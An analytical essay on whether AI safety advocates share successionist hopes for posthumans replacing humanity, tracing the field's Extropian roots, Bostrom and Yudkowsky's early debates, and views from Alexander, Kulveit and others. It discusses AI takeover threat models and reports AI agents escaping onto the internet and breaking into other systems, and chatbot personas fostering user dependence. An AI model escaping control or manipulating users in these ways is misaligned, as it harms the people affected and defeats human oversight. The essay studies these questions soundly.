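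In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan argues that Torres confuses what people believe with the assumptions behind their conversations. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree about a great deal, such as voting and the right to criticise rulers, but quoting a Republican would not show what Democrats want. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen share several assumptions about AI, but Yudkowsky wants to halt the research indefinitely while Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Brennan adds that many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism.

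This is a good reply to the argument from the label, but Brennan seems not to notice how much of a concession it involves. Brennan says Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that intelligences descended from humanity "can and should spread across the stars", which is quite close to step 2 of the critics' argument. This assumption stops short of the claim that humans should disappear, but most voters have never considered it, so it isn't a neutral background assumption like the belief in elections in American politics.

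Torres's more recent writing partly answers Brennan. In the October essay, Torres describes TESCREAL as the dominant worldview in Silicon Valley and a TESCREAList as anyone who accepts it. Torres also stresses how fiercely TESCREALists disagree over which posthumans should take over. The new definition avoids the complaint that Torres treats seven communities as one. But if a TESCREAList is anyone who accepts the posthuman vision, then TESCREALists want posthumans by definition. The interesting question is then how many AI safety advocates are TESCREALists, which the definition doesn't settle.

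To establish a **shared history**, critics would need evidence about who founded, joined and funded both movements. Even strong evidence of this kind wouldn't show what people in AI safety want now, just as chemistry's origins in alchemy don't show that chemists want to make gold. The critics would also have to show that the original goals still influence decisions, for example because the same people are in charge, or because funders turn away researchers who don't share those goals.

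Critics can connect successionists to safety advocates through **shared premises**, even if the people involved have never met. If both groups believe that a mind's value doesn't depend on its species, for instance, critics can ask why the advocates don't reach the successionists' conclusion. But one premise is rarely enough to support a conclusion. A person might accept that digital minds could matter just as much as humans and still think it wrong to kill humans to make room for them, for the same reason that it is wrong to kill one human to make room for two. To make this connection, critics need to identify the other premises that successionism requires and show that safety advocates hold those too.

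The last possibility is **shared consequences**, which Torres now emphasises. In November 2026, Torres wrote that AI companies warn that everyone will die if superintelligence is misaligned, but don't mention that humans will almost certainly die out if it is "aligned" with the TESCREAL worldview. This argument doesn't depend on whether safety advocates are sincere, because they could love humanity and still unintentionally bring about its end.

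This is a forecast, so the evidence for it would have to be about how posthumans or superintelligences would behave, what might restrain them, and how likely a superintelligence that follows its makers' wishes would be to let ordinary people live as they like. Quotations can't do much to establish it. The critics also need to say what they are comparing safety work with. If the alternative is a worldwide ban that holds, work that makes superintelligence seem manageable could put humanity at greater risk. If companies are going to build superintelligence anyway, the alternative is the same technology with less effort to make it safe.

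According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps even a permanent one. Some safety advocates also want an indefinite halt, so it is strange to accuse them of hastening a posthuman future.

Torres's expectations about superintelligence are also in tension. In the bioethics paper, Torres is "quite skeptical" of the arguments that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, yet later predicts that aligned superintelligence would almost certainly end the species. Torres could consistently reply that the prediction applies only if the companies build what they say they want, but then the danger would be only as likely as their success.

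### Whether new forms of life push out the old

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade who edited a book on global catastrophic risks with Bostrom, challenges the idea that posthumans would mean the end of humans. He is responding mainly to the poet and critic Adam Kirsch, not to Torres. In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), Kirsch argues that radical environmentalists and transhumanists, who otherwise have little in common, both look forward to a world without us. Radical environmentalists think the planet would be better off without people, and transhumanists want to create new forms of intelligent life.

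Ćirković calls this a false symmetry, because evolutionary progress doesn't require older forms to die out. Complex cells didn't eliminate bacteria, which gained more places to live. Microbes that avoid oxygen survived the arrival of those that use it, and birds flourished alongside mammals. He argues that if AI is the next step in evolution, that gives no reason to think it will exterminate anyone.

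He is right that replacement isn't inevitable, though some critics and successionists talk as if it were. But his examples are large groups of organisms, and single species fare much worse. Birds as a whole are doing well, but the moa, a giant flightless bird, died out within a couple of centuries of people reaching New Zealand. *Homo sapiens* is one species, and all its closest relatives are extinct. The microbes that avoid oxygen also survived largely in places where their rivals couldn't follow, such as deep mud, and it isn't obvious where humans could find such a refuge from a superintelligence.

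Torres's case against coexistence depends on humans being powerless and using resources that others want, not on evolution progressing from lower to higher forms, so it would hold even if this objection were correct. Ćirković would need to explain why posthumans would tolerate humans using those resources. His examples from biology don't show this, because bacteria have never needed anyone's tolerance to survive.

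Ćirković also says that most living transhumanists don't consider the extinction of ordinary humanity necessary, unavoidable or desirable. Torres says that most TESCREALists think posthumans should displace humanity. These claims are hard to reconcile because the two groups overlap heavily. Ćirković gives no figures for his claim. Torres relies on a long collection of quotations, which shows that some prominent people hold the view Torres describes but not that most TESCREALists do.

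Some of Ćirković's own remarks resemble those Torres collects, although his essay sets out to show that transhumanism isn't against humanity. He writes that a future without beings in human bodies could still have human values. He also approvingly quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that human-level AIs will literally be our descendants, and that fighting them for being strange would be a mistake by the standards of natural selection. Ćirković doesn't say that humans should disappear, but he is plainly less troubled by the prospect than most people would be. Torres finds roughly this attitude throughout the movement.

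He thinks Becker contradicts himself by calling superintelligence an impossible fantasy and also demanding strict regulation to stop companies from building it. But people can do a lot of damage while attempting the impossible. Alchemists never made gold, and some poisoned themselves with mercury. Becker can consistently hold that superintelligence will never arrive and that the money, electricity and political influence devoted to it are doing harm now. If he is right that it will never arrive, though, he can't accuse AI safety advocates of helping to replace humanity with it.

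Ćirković and Torres unexpectedly agree that there is no stable middle position, but for different reasons. Ćirković thinks humanity can't stay as it is, because evolution will continue and unenhanced people may be unable to handle dangers such as a terrorist with a weapon of mass destruction. Torres thinks humans can't safely share the world with posthumans. If both are right, ordinary humans have no long-term future with or without superintelligence, and can choose only how long they last and how they are treated until then.

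## The common origins of successionists and AI safety advocates

The critics' claim that AI safety grew out of a posthuman worldview is largely true of the field's first institutions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who did more than almost anyone to start the field, both posted in the 1990s to the email list of the Extropians, a group who hoped technology would carry them beyond the human condition. In December 1998 they argued there about whether to make sure that a superintelligence would be kind to humans. Yudkowsky thought it would be immoral to make sure of this, though he now wants AI research halted.

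### The Extropians

Max More, a British-born philosopher, led the Extropian movement. He and T. O. Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They used the word to mean order, intelligence and growth, the opposite of entropy. The Observer (1995) described the Extropians as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. Most of them had never met another Extropian and took part only by email, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism*.

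Hans Moravec wrote for the Extropians, though he may not have joined their mailing list. Their magazine, *Extropy*, printed his *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1993), which opens with the prediction that space will belong to machines because human bodies are badly suited to it. The proceedings of the first Extropian conference, held in 1994, include his *The Age of Robots*.

The economist Robin Hanson led a discussion on the list in September 1998 about the singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears. Bostrom was a student in London. In *Apology for an Old Email* (Bostrom, 2023), about a racist message he sent to the list in 1996, he recalls posting occasionally for a few years. Yudkowsky was posting by November 1996, when he was seventeen.

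Extropians officially hoped that people would transform themselves. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) called humanity "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence", but he also wrote that individuals should decide for themselves whether and how to change. He expected people to eventually merge with their technology. These views don't require anyone to make way for a separate species of machine.

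Members disagreed about Moravec, who did expect separate machines. In August 1996 one of them, Lyle Burkhead, asked what people should do about those who imagined "setting forces in motion that would kill billions of obsolete people". He wondered whether to join them, assassinate them or do nothing. More (1996) replied that Moravec wasn't planning to kill anyone, and that in his scenario humans could become posthuman if they chose, while the rest might eventually be "consumed" or might be left alone. He added that dying out was "any human's fate anyway in a few decades". That remark treats the end of the species as no worse than the ordinary deaths of its members, which is much of what critics object to. But More thought Moravec was wrong about what would happen, and he wanted people to upgrade themselves to make the "nasty possibilities" less likely.

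Other members were more fatalistic. In May 2000 someone suggested that humans who refused to change might find a niche, like species that have hardly changed for hundreds of millions of years. Hanson answered that very few of the species alive 400 million years ago are still around. In January 2001 the programmer Hal Finney defended Moravec's "mind children", asking in effect why people should honour their biological offspring but fear those of their minds. Fehlinger (2001) replied that Moravec painted "some pretty scary pictures".

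In these posts, Extropians were already arguing with each other about whether to welcome or fear machine successors. These are only a few posts from a busy list, so we can't tell from them what a typical Extropian believed.

### Yudkowsky's trust in superintelligence

Yudkowsky (1996) told the list that his new web page, *Staring Into The Singularity*, included an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" By 1998 he was justifying this goal by arguing that nobody knew what was objectively right but a superintelligence could find out, so creating one was the best thing anyone could do.

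Bostrom (1998) rejected the first premise. He wrote that everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If people already knew some simple moral truths, he argued, one of them might be that those now alive should get the chance to survive the singularity. In that case, it would be right to wait a year if doing so would greatly improve their chances. Bostrom thought it would be good to create superintelligent posthumans, but also good "if *we* get to become such beings".

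Yudkowsky replied that if saving people was the moral thing to do, a superintelligence would see that for itself. Bostrom answered that a superintelligence might recognise what was good and still not be motivated to do it, just as some very intelligent humans are wicked. He wanted its makers to give it strong moral drives that put great value on human survival.

Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He thought programmers would make mistakes in stating their values, and that those mistakes could grow as the machine became more intelligent. If they told it to value human survival but defined "human" too rigidly, it might keep people alive for billions of years, forbid them to upload themselves or even to relieve their boredom, and leave them screaming. He thought making sure the AI was kind to humans would be as immoral as "torturing little children to death", and preferred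 to have it look for correct answers, whatever they turned out to be.

His example is still relevant, because alignment researchers still worry about a powerful system that follows a badly stated goal to the letter. His conclusion is weaker. If people can't state their values well enough to give them to a machine, that is at least as good a reason not to build the machine yet.

Bostrom answered the next day. He thought safeguards could reduce the danger, for example a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the machine's other laws by democratic vote. Even if favouring human survival were slightly immoral, he would still do it, because people want to survive, and no one could fairly ask them to engineer their "own martyrdom". He also thought favouring human survival was wise insurance, because if human life turned out to have great moral value after all, letting a superintelligence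 destroy it would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did.

Bostrom's proposal was an early sketch of alignment, and it contains evidence for both the critics and their opponents. He wanted the machine to value both human survival and people's "gradual metamorphoses into posthumans". So at least one founder of the field hoped from the start that an aligned superintelligence would help people become posthuman. Bostrom conceded that humans who refused to upload might be "a waste of resources", but said that the universe had plenty and people should be generous. This coexistence view depends on the goodwill that Torres doubts posthumans would have. But Bostrom was arguing against someone who thought it wrong to protect humans at all.

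Yudkowsky remained confident for the next year or so. In February 1999 he wrote that goals were "entirely unnecessary" to a mind, and that superintelligences would therefore pay little attention to the goals they started with. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesign itself. He wanted it finished by 2010, preferably by 2005.

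Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence soon partly for safety, because he feared that war fought with nanotechnology, machines built atom by atom, would wipe out humanity unless a superintelligence arrived first. He wrote that billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure. But he defined failure itself as an event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, which excluded a case where a superintelligence killed all humans and survived.

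His politics at the time resembled those of today's effective accelerationists. He wanted open-source development and an AI industry that grew as fast as the web had. He advised supporters to fight AI regulation and to evade any that passed, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China. In *Principle of Nonsuppression*, a September 1999 post, he wondered whether opposition to suppressing technology should be one of the movement's principles.

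### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky described what happened next in two essays from September 2008, now on LessWrong, the rationalist community's website. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalls once thinking he could prove that building a superintelligence was right. He reasoned that if life had meaning, a superintelligence would discover what was right and do it. If life had no meaning, nothing was right or wrong, so building one would not be wrong and he could ignore this case.

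In 2000 Yudkowsky thought of a small problem, which was that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. At first he dismissed it, because in a meaningless world it wouldn't be right to respect their wishes either. But he realised that such people had a reason to oppose his project now and to support one that would respect their wishes. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding Yudkowsky's new Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky didn't want Atkins to regret what he was funding.

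So he tried to design a fallback morality, in case superintelligences did not get their motives from pure logic. For the first time, he had to think about what a programmer would write. He had planned the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as a way to reach superintelligence quickly, but it became one of the first organisations in AI safety.

The larger change came in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what would have happened if anyone had carried them out. He compares himself to someone who had planned to build a gun, load it and fire it at his own head.

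He had come to accept that intelligence doesn't by itself produce good goals. An AI that plans ranks the results it predicts by some standard. Greater intelligence improves its predictions and plans but gives it no reason to replace that standard with a kinder one. A chess program a billion times better would still play for checkmate. An AI could also learn everything about human ethics without caring about it, as a historian can understand a religion without believing in it. Bostrom later named this idea the orthogonality thesis, meaning that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

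The thesis doesn't imply that AI will be hostile. Yudkowsky's fear also depends on the claim that very few of the goals a mind could have would lead it to keep people alive and well. He complains that when he explained how few such goals there were, other AI developers asked how he could be sure they wouldn't win the lottery.

Some philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant would reject Yudkowsky's starting point. They hold that a fully rational being has reason to be moral whatever it wants, so a superintelligence that reasoned perfectly might behave well. Yudkowsky's essays don't refute this view. But a developer who relies on it is risking everyone's life on a disputed theory in ethics, and on the machine being rational in Kant's sense.

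Yudkowsky decided not to go ahead until he knew it was safe, and compared the alternative to stepping on ground that might contain a landmine. In the comments, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, called this strategy risky. He expected that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful system, so anyone who insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race. Another commenter replied that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless it is a good place to be. Developers who worry about AI still disagree about whether to wait.

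The essays are one man's account of his conversion, written six to eight years later and meant to persuade other AI developers. But his old posts confirm his original views, and he had little reason to invent such an embarrassing past. He also writes that people who admitted "I'm not ready to write code" lost a lot of status among those who wanted to build AI.

The word "conversion" overstates how much Yudkowsky's views changed. He had stopped trusting an AI to choose humanity's future, but still hoped for people who were more than human. A reader of the second essay quotes him writing in December 2002 that he would like research organisations to work on enhancing human intelligence.

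### Bostrom's definition of existential risk

Bostrom had never held the view that Yudkowsky abandoned. He spent the next few years turning the Extropians' hopes into academic philosophy. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied threats to humanity.

The idea of existential risk connected the two interests. Bostrom's definition covers both the annihilation of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent loss of most of its potential. What counts as such a loss depends on one's view of that potential. His 2002 paper explicitly counts as an existential catastrophe a "crunch", in which human life continues but humankind permanently loses its chance to develop into posthumanity.

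If a world government permanently banned all research into AI and human enhancement, and people then lived in peace and good health for a billion years, the outcome would be a catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. It would fall in the same broad category as extinction, though he needn't have thought it equally bad. Few voters would call it a catastrophe at all. This strongly supports the critics' claim that posthuman hopes shaped the field's basic vocabulary.

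But Bostrom thought that some posthuman futures could be catastrophes. The same paper also describes a "whimper", in which a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually loses nearly everything people value. A galaxy full of efficient machines with no friendship, joy or beauty could therefore be an existential catastrophe, even if it descended from humans and used energy extremely well. Guillaume Verdon's argument from thermodynamics includes no comparable way for a successor civilisation to fail.

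In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated what might be lost if humanity was slow to settle space. Reaching the surrounding group of galaxies one second sooner could mean more than 10^29 additional human lives. He still concluded that utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose only one percent of that time, whereas extinction would lose all of it. On those assumptions, it would be worth waiting ten million years to lower the risk of extinction by little more than one percentage point.

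Gleiberman (2023) argues in *Effective Altruism* that transhumanists turned to safety largely because their open enthusiasm had made them look like cranks. Her evidence includes a 2002 document in which James Hughes, a leading transhumanist, advised the movement to win public support by stressing safety and fairness.

She has shown that some transhumanists saw safety as good publicity, but the timing doesn't support this as an explanation of the whole field. In 1998, four years before Hughes's document, Bostrom argued on a list for fellow enthusiasts that humans should be protected from superintelligence, and there was no sceptical public there to win over. Brennan points out that he also developed the idea that people should avoid creating technologies that pose an outsized risk of harm. Someone who only wanted to make those technologies respectable would be unlikely to advise that.

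### What common origins can prove

Successionists and some safety advocates both use words such as "singularity", "uploading" and "posthuman" because an earlier generation discussed all of these in the same places. They share some hopes for the same reason, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky carried those hopes into their work on safety.

The common origins of successionists and AI safety advocates are weak evidence that both groups want humans to disappear. In the 1990s very few people thought that a superintelligence was possible in their lifetimes, and anyone who didn't think so had no reason to worry about one. The first people to worry were therefore likely to come from groups that took the idea seriously, and most such groups were enthusiastic about it. That would be true whether or not they secretly wanted humans to be replaced.

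People also leave movements, so Yudkowsky's old posts are good evidence of what he thought at nineteen but not of what he wants now. Torres's years as a longtermist likewise don't show that Torres is one today. The critics have a better case with Bostrom, because his definition of existential risk is still in use and he never disowned the hopes behind it.

A March 2026 lecture published by Public Seminar offers some evidence on whether the founders' goals still guide the field. It traces longtermism from the Extropian list through Bostrom's institute, where Toby Ord worked, and describes how technology billionaires have funded research organisations in the field. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found two of them. Such donors can influence which questions researchers study. But the lecture's main complaint is that longtermism draws attention away from the harm AI companies do now,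 which could be true even if every longtermist wanted humans to last for ever.

Worry about intelligent machines is also older than the Extropians. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines might pursue purposes people had stated badly.

Several of the best-known safety advocates came from mainstream AI research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. All three had long careers in the field before they became prominent for warning about it. They had some contact with the older group's ideas. Russell, for example, discusses Bostrom's arguments in *Human Compatible*. But a person can accept Bostrom's argument about badly chosen goals without sharing his hopes for mind uploading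 or settling space.

Mainstream AI researchers can also favor succession. Richard Sutton, who spent his career in the same academic field as Hinton and Bengio, wants people to embrace it.

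## What AI safety advocates say about replacing humans

The origins of AI safety are weak evidence of what its advocates want now, and their own statements are better. By definition, these advocates oppose an AI takeover that would kill everyone. Fewer have said whether they would mind if beings very unlike today's humans peacefully inherited the world, and some who have discussed it wouldn't mind.

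### What people agreed to by signing the joint statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run companies that build some of the most advanced AI.

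The statement doesn't define extinction. In theory, a signer could have been using Bostrom's broad definition of humanity, under which humanity survives as long as some intelligent life from Earth does. That reading is strained, because the statement compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war, which people fear because they kill. But signing didn't commit anyone to keeping humans in charge, leaving human nature unchanged or never building superintelligence, so Altman could sign in good faith while expecting people to merge with machines.

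The Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark co-founded, asked for much more in October 2025. Signers of its statement call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The dangers listed in the preamble include economic obsolescence and disempowerment as well as extinction. Hinton, Bengio and Russell also signed this one, and so did people outside AI, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist.

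A successionist would find it hard to sign that statement. Richard Sutton objects to controlling powerful AIs, and the worthy successor Daniel Faggella describes would make the decisions itself. The demand for public support also answers the complaint that a few people in California are choosing everybody's future. But the prohibition could end one day, so someone who hopes for a posthuman civilisation could sign if they were willing to wait until scientists and the public approved.

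People can also sign the same statement for opposite reasons. One signer may think no machine should ever replace humanity, while another may want to make sure the right kind of machine does.

### Different objections to replacement

Some AI safety advocates think it would be wrong for anything to replace humanity, however intelligent or happy it was. Others object to successors that are unconscious or have no worthwhile goals. Some could accept very different descendants if people chose them freely. A person can hold both of these last two views, insisting that the successors have good lives and that nobody forces them on anyone.

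Hinton treats replacement as a bad outcome, though he has used language that sounds like Hans Moravec's. In May 2023, just after he left Google, he warned that it was quite conceivable that humanity was "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, because a baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of where a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He said that a superintelligence that didn't parent him would replace him.

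Moravec and Sutton compare AIs to humanity's children, but Hinton compares humans to the children and AIs to the parents. Parents feed and protect a baby, but they also make the family's decisions. Hinton wants humans to survive and seems ready to give up much of their authority in exchange.

Russell's position is more open, since it rules out only replacement that people don't want. He proposes in *Human Compatible* that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are. Such a machine would not have survival or power as a goal of its own, so it could never replace humanity for its own sake. If people wanted to become posthuman, though, it would presumably help them.

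Bengio has tried to avoid building anything that could be a successor. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop what he calls "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without having goals of its own. This work strongly suggests that he doesn't want AIs to take over in the near future, but it isn't evidence of what he thinks humans should be like in ten thousand years.

Tegmark objects most clearly to unconscious successors. He argues in *Life 3.0* that a universe without conscious beings would have no meaning or beauty, and suggests renaming our species *Homo sentiens* because he thinks the capacity for experience matters more than superior intelligence. This argument gives him a reason to fear a galaxy of unfeeling machines, but anyone who wants humans to survive even if their successors would be joyful needs a further argument.

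### Scott Alexander's conditions

Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) discusses Larry Page's quarrel with Elon Musk and effective accelerationists who don't care if AI replaces humans. Alexander had thought that their values and his were too far apart, but he found he could imagine some futures in which he would agree with them and others in which he wouldn't.

In the future he could live with, AIs are much like humans but smarter. They share the Earth peacefully with people for a while, and some merge with them. Then the AIs and cyborgs set off to settle the galaxy, while the remaining humans either stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because sex robots turn out to be more fun than relationships. There is still art, philosophy and political squabbling, though today's humans wouldn't understand much of it. In the future he dreads, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips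 kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Nothing in that future is conscious, and the AI does research only to make paperclips more efficiently.

Alexander expects something in between, and whether he would call it a catastrophe depends on what the AIs are like. He discusses three features in particular:

- **Consciousness.** Losing it forever would be a loss to the universe, and maybe a total loss. With luck, anything clever enough to outcompete humans would be conscious too. But consciousness might come with only a few of the many useful ways to process information.
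- **Individuality.** He would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly separate individuals. Millions of copies of a chatbot can run at once, but together they might be less like a nation than like a hive mind.
- **Art, science, philosophy and curiosity.** Almost any AI would study physics, because physics helps with almost any goal. Music doesn't. Alexander suspects that humans have it as a by-product of how their brains work, so an AI that developers had ruthlessly optimised for one task might have none.

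Alexander recognizes that a mind could have all three features and still be a murderer. He imagines a fleet of advanced aliens, conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, on their way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would want humans to win. He doesn't think that would be bigotry, just as it wasn't racist for Native Americans to want English colonists not to wipe them out. Murdering people violates their rights, however sophisticated the murderer is, so he would find it easiest to accept AI successors that didn't want to take over by force.

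The absence of force is a weaker test than free choice. If humanity died out because people found robots more fun than spouses, nobody would have been forced, but nobody would have decided that humanity should end, either. Billions of people would each have made a private decision, and many might have voted against the result. A company could even design its robots to have that effect. This is close to the gradual disempowerment that Jan Kulveit and his colleagues describe, in which humanity loses power without being attacked.

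Alexander also doubts that people could merge with machines to avoid being replaced, as Altman and Musk hope. He argues that people have never merged with their tools. Surgeons could implant a sword in someone's arm, but it would be a terrible idea. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects people who merge with AI to fall almost as far behind it as everyone else. If he is right, most of the minds in a posthuman galaxy will never have been human, even if everyone who wants to merge is free to do so.

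At the end of the essay, Alexander writes that the work needed "to make a successor species we can be proud of" is the same as the work needed to trust such a species with decisions about humanity's fate. Critics could fairly quote this as an example of a prominent writer on AI safety treating safety research as useful preparation for a successor. But he also writes that maybe the future should be human and maybe it shouldn't. He thinks the AIs he could accept won't appear by default, and he opposes the kinds of succession he thinks are likely.

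### Kulveit on why successionism spreads

Kulveit is one of the safety researchers who argue against successionism by name. He believes it is "both false and dangerous", but most of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* is about why it might spread whether or not it is true.

Kulveit starts from a theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. Beliefs that lead to conflicting predictions cause discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, and people tend to welcome an idea that relieves it. When many people share the same discomfort, they keep passing around variations on existing ideas. Most of these don't catch on, but eventually someone finds a combination that makes people feel better, and it spreads.

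He finds five sources of discomfort about AI:

1. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, but almost nobody wants to be the villain.
2. It is sad to think that machines may make human achievements irrelevant.
3. Extinction is dreadful to think about at all.
4. People want to be on the winning side of history.
5. Centuries of experience have taught people that technology usually makes life better, which is hard to square with warnings that this technology might end it.

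Successionism relieves all of these tensions at once by letting people who build AI believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. A researcher who thinks AI is humanity's noble heir can work on it with a clear conscience, even if the heir kills everyone. Kulveit thinks most researchers settle for a milder belief, such as that the risk is small or that it is better for "the good guys" to build AI first. He considers successionism less common but unsurprising.

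Kulveit expects successionists to assemble their ideology from existing ideas. Some of these make humanity seem less worth keeping, such as guilt over what people have done to animals and the environment. He quotes a tweet by Faggella about "dumb apes". Others make the successor seem more deserving, such as the idea that AIs are our children, or Guillaume Verdon's argument that the universe favours whatever captures the most energy. People can also present succession as destiny, and Kulveit points out that every genocidal ideology has claimed to know where history is going.

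The last ingredient is the celebration of strength and conquest. Kulveit's example comes from Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which adapts a passage by Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, an Italian Futurist who co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto. Andreessen himself wants machines to work for people. The quotation is evidence that these ideas are in circulation, but it doesn't show that everyone who uses them is a successionist.

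Chatbots may also help spread the ideology. According to Kulveit, a chatbot persona that claims to be conscious, or that forms an emotional bond with a user, is more likely to get people to protect it and pass it on. AI companies discourage such personas because they want assistants that seem harmless and content. He therefore expects chatbots to spread a softer message about partnership between humans and AI, or about cosmic evolution, with little open talk of replacement.

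This is a plausible account of why a tired engineer might like successionism, but Kulveit supports it with quotations from a handful of people and doesn't measure whether anxious AI workers are more likely to accept the idea. The account also fits Moravec poorly, because he published *Mind Children* in 1988, when superhuman AI seemed decades away and hardly anyone accused AI researchers of endangering the world, so he had little guilt to relieve. Kulveit could reply that he is explaining why the idea spreads, not how it originated. People can explain belief in AI danger in the same way, since it is flattering to be one of the few who see a catastrophe coming, but neither explanation shows that the belief it explains is false.

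In an appendix, Kulveit argues directly against successionism. One of his arguments is that successionists switch between two claims. He says that when challenged, they defend the modest claim that some form of succession might someday be desirable, but otherwise they proceed as if they had established a much bolder one, that whatever succession happens will be good if nobody prevents it. Sutton's move from "inevitable" to "should be embraced" somewhat resembles this switch.

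Another argument is that an AI can be persuasive without being wise. Some personas of ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, led users to become emotionally dependent and to campaign for AI rights. Kulveit doubts that anyone would want that model running the future, and he expects later systems to be far more persuasive. A superintelligence could convince people that it was a worthy successor when it wasn't, which is a serious problem for Faggella.

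His simplest argument is about legitimacy. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so he argues that successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. He adds that nobody alive has the right to decide this for all future people, and that going extinct would betray the ancestors who struggled to get humanity this far. These objections apply whatever the successor is like.

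But Kulveit doesn't rule it out forever. He writes that some future version of humanity may want to do "some handover", but that people should first become much smarter and wiser, individually and collectively. A handover after careful thought would be very different from losing the world to uncontrolled competition. So even an outspoken opponent of successionism leaves room for the choice that Torres fears, though he puts it a long way off. Some of his readers are much less accommodating, including one who commented that "stop trying to murder our children, you sick freaks" deserved a place in public debate.

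Olle Häggström, a Swedish statistician who has warned about AI for years, also wrote a Substack essay in 2026 about those who welcome humanity's end. Torres cites it and Sigal Samuel's Vox article, but objects that the term "AI successionism" is too narrow. The objection partly applies to Kulveit too, because his definition covers replacement by AI and doesn't mention people who would rather turn into something else.

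### What Yudkowsky and Soares warn about

Torres's strongest evidence concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that humans will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build.

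Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that developers grow AIs more than they design them, so AIs end up with drives that nobody asked for. He said these drives can be "kind of cute" in today's systems, but much smarter AIs with such drives would rearrange the world "for their own weird purposes, and we die as a side effect."

Soares appears to believe this. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he has stopped saving for retirement and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. In September 2026 he and Yudkowsky marked their book's first anniversary with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". Their review of the year describes AI agents that escaped onto the internet from inside OpenAI and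 broke into other companies' systems. These warnings concern the deaths of people now alive and don't depend on an unusual definition of humanity.

Torres responded to the book in a Truthdig article, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, accusing Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding what they want. Torres says they object to human extinction only if humans leave no posthuman descendants, and that they wouldn't mind if *Homo sapiens* disappeared after creating such descendants.

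As evidence, the article quotes a footnote in a 2024 report, where MIRI wrote that it would be "tragic" if people didn't build smarter-than-human systems "someday", because so much potential would go to waste. MIRI wanted humanity to build them once people knew how to do so safely. Most people who buy a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* probably don't expect MIRI's leaders to hold this view.

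Torres goes further and writes that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence "as quickly as possible". The footnote doesn't support that, since "someday" and "only once we know how" are compatible with waiting a century. People who wanted it quickly would also be unlikely to campaign for a worldwide halt. Torres supports a halt too, so for now they want almost the same thing, but Torres wants it to be permanent because Torres doesn't believe anyone could keep a constantly changing superintelligence under control.

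Whether the book is misleading is harder to judge. A doctor can warn people off a contaminated drug without telling them which drug he hopes will replace it. But Yudkowsky and Soares are asking voters for an enormous political effort, and some voters would want to know what they hope will happen when the ban ends. The book does contain a hint. In a sentence that Torres quotes, they write that humanity shouldn't "go extinct and be replaced by something bleak". A reader who noticed the last three words might ask what Yudkowsky and Soares would think of a replacement that wasn't bleak.

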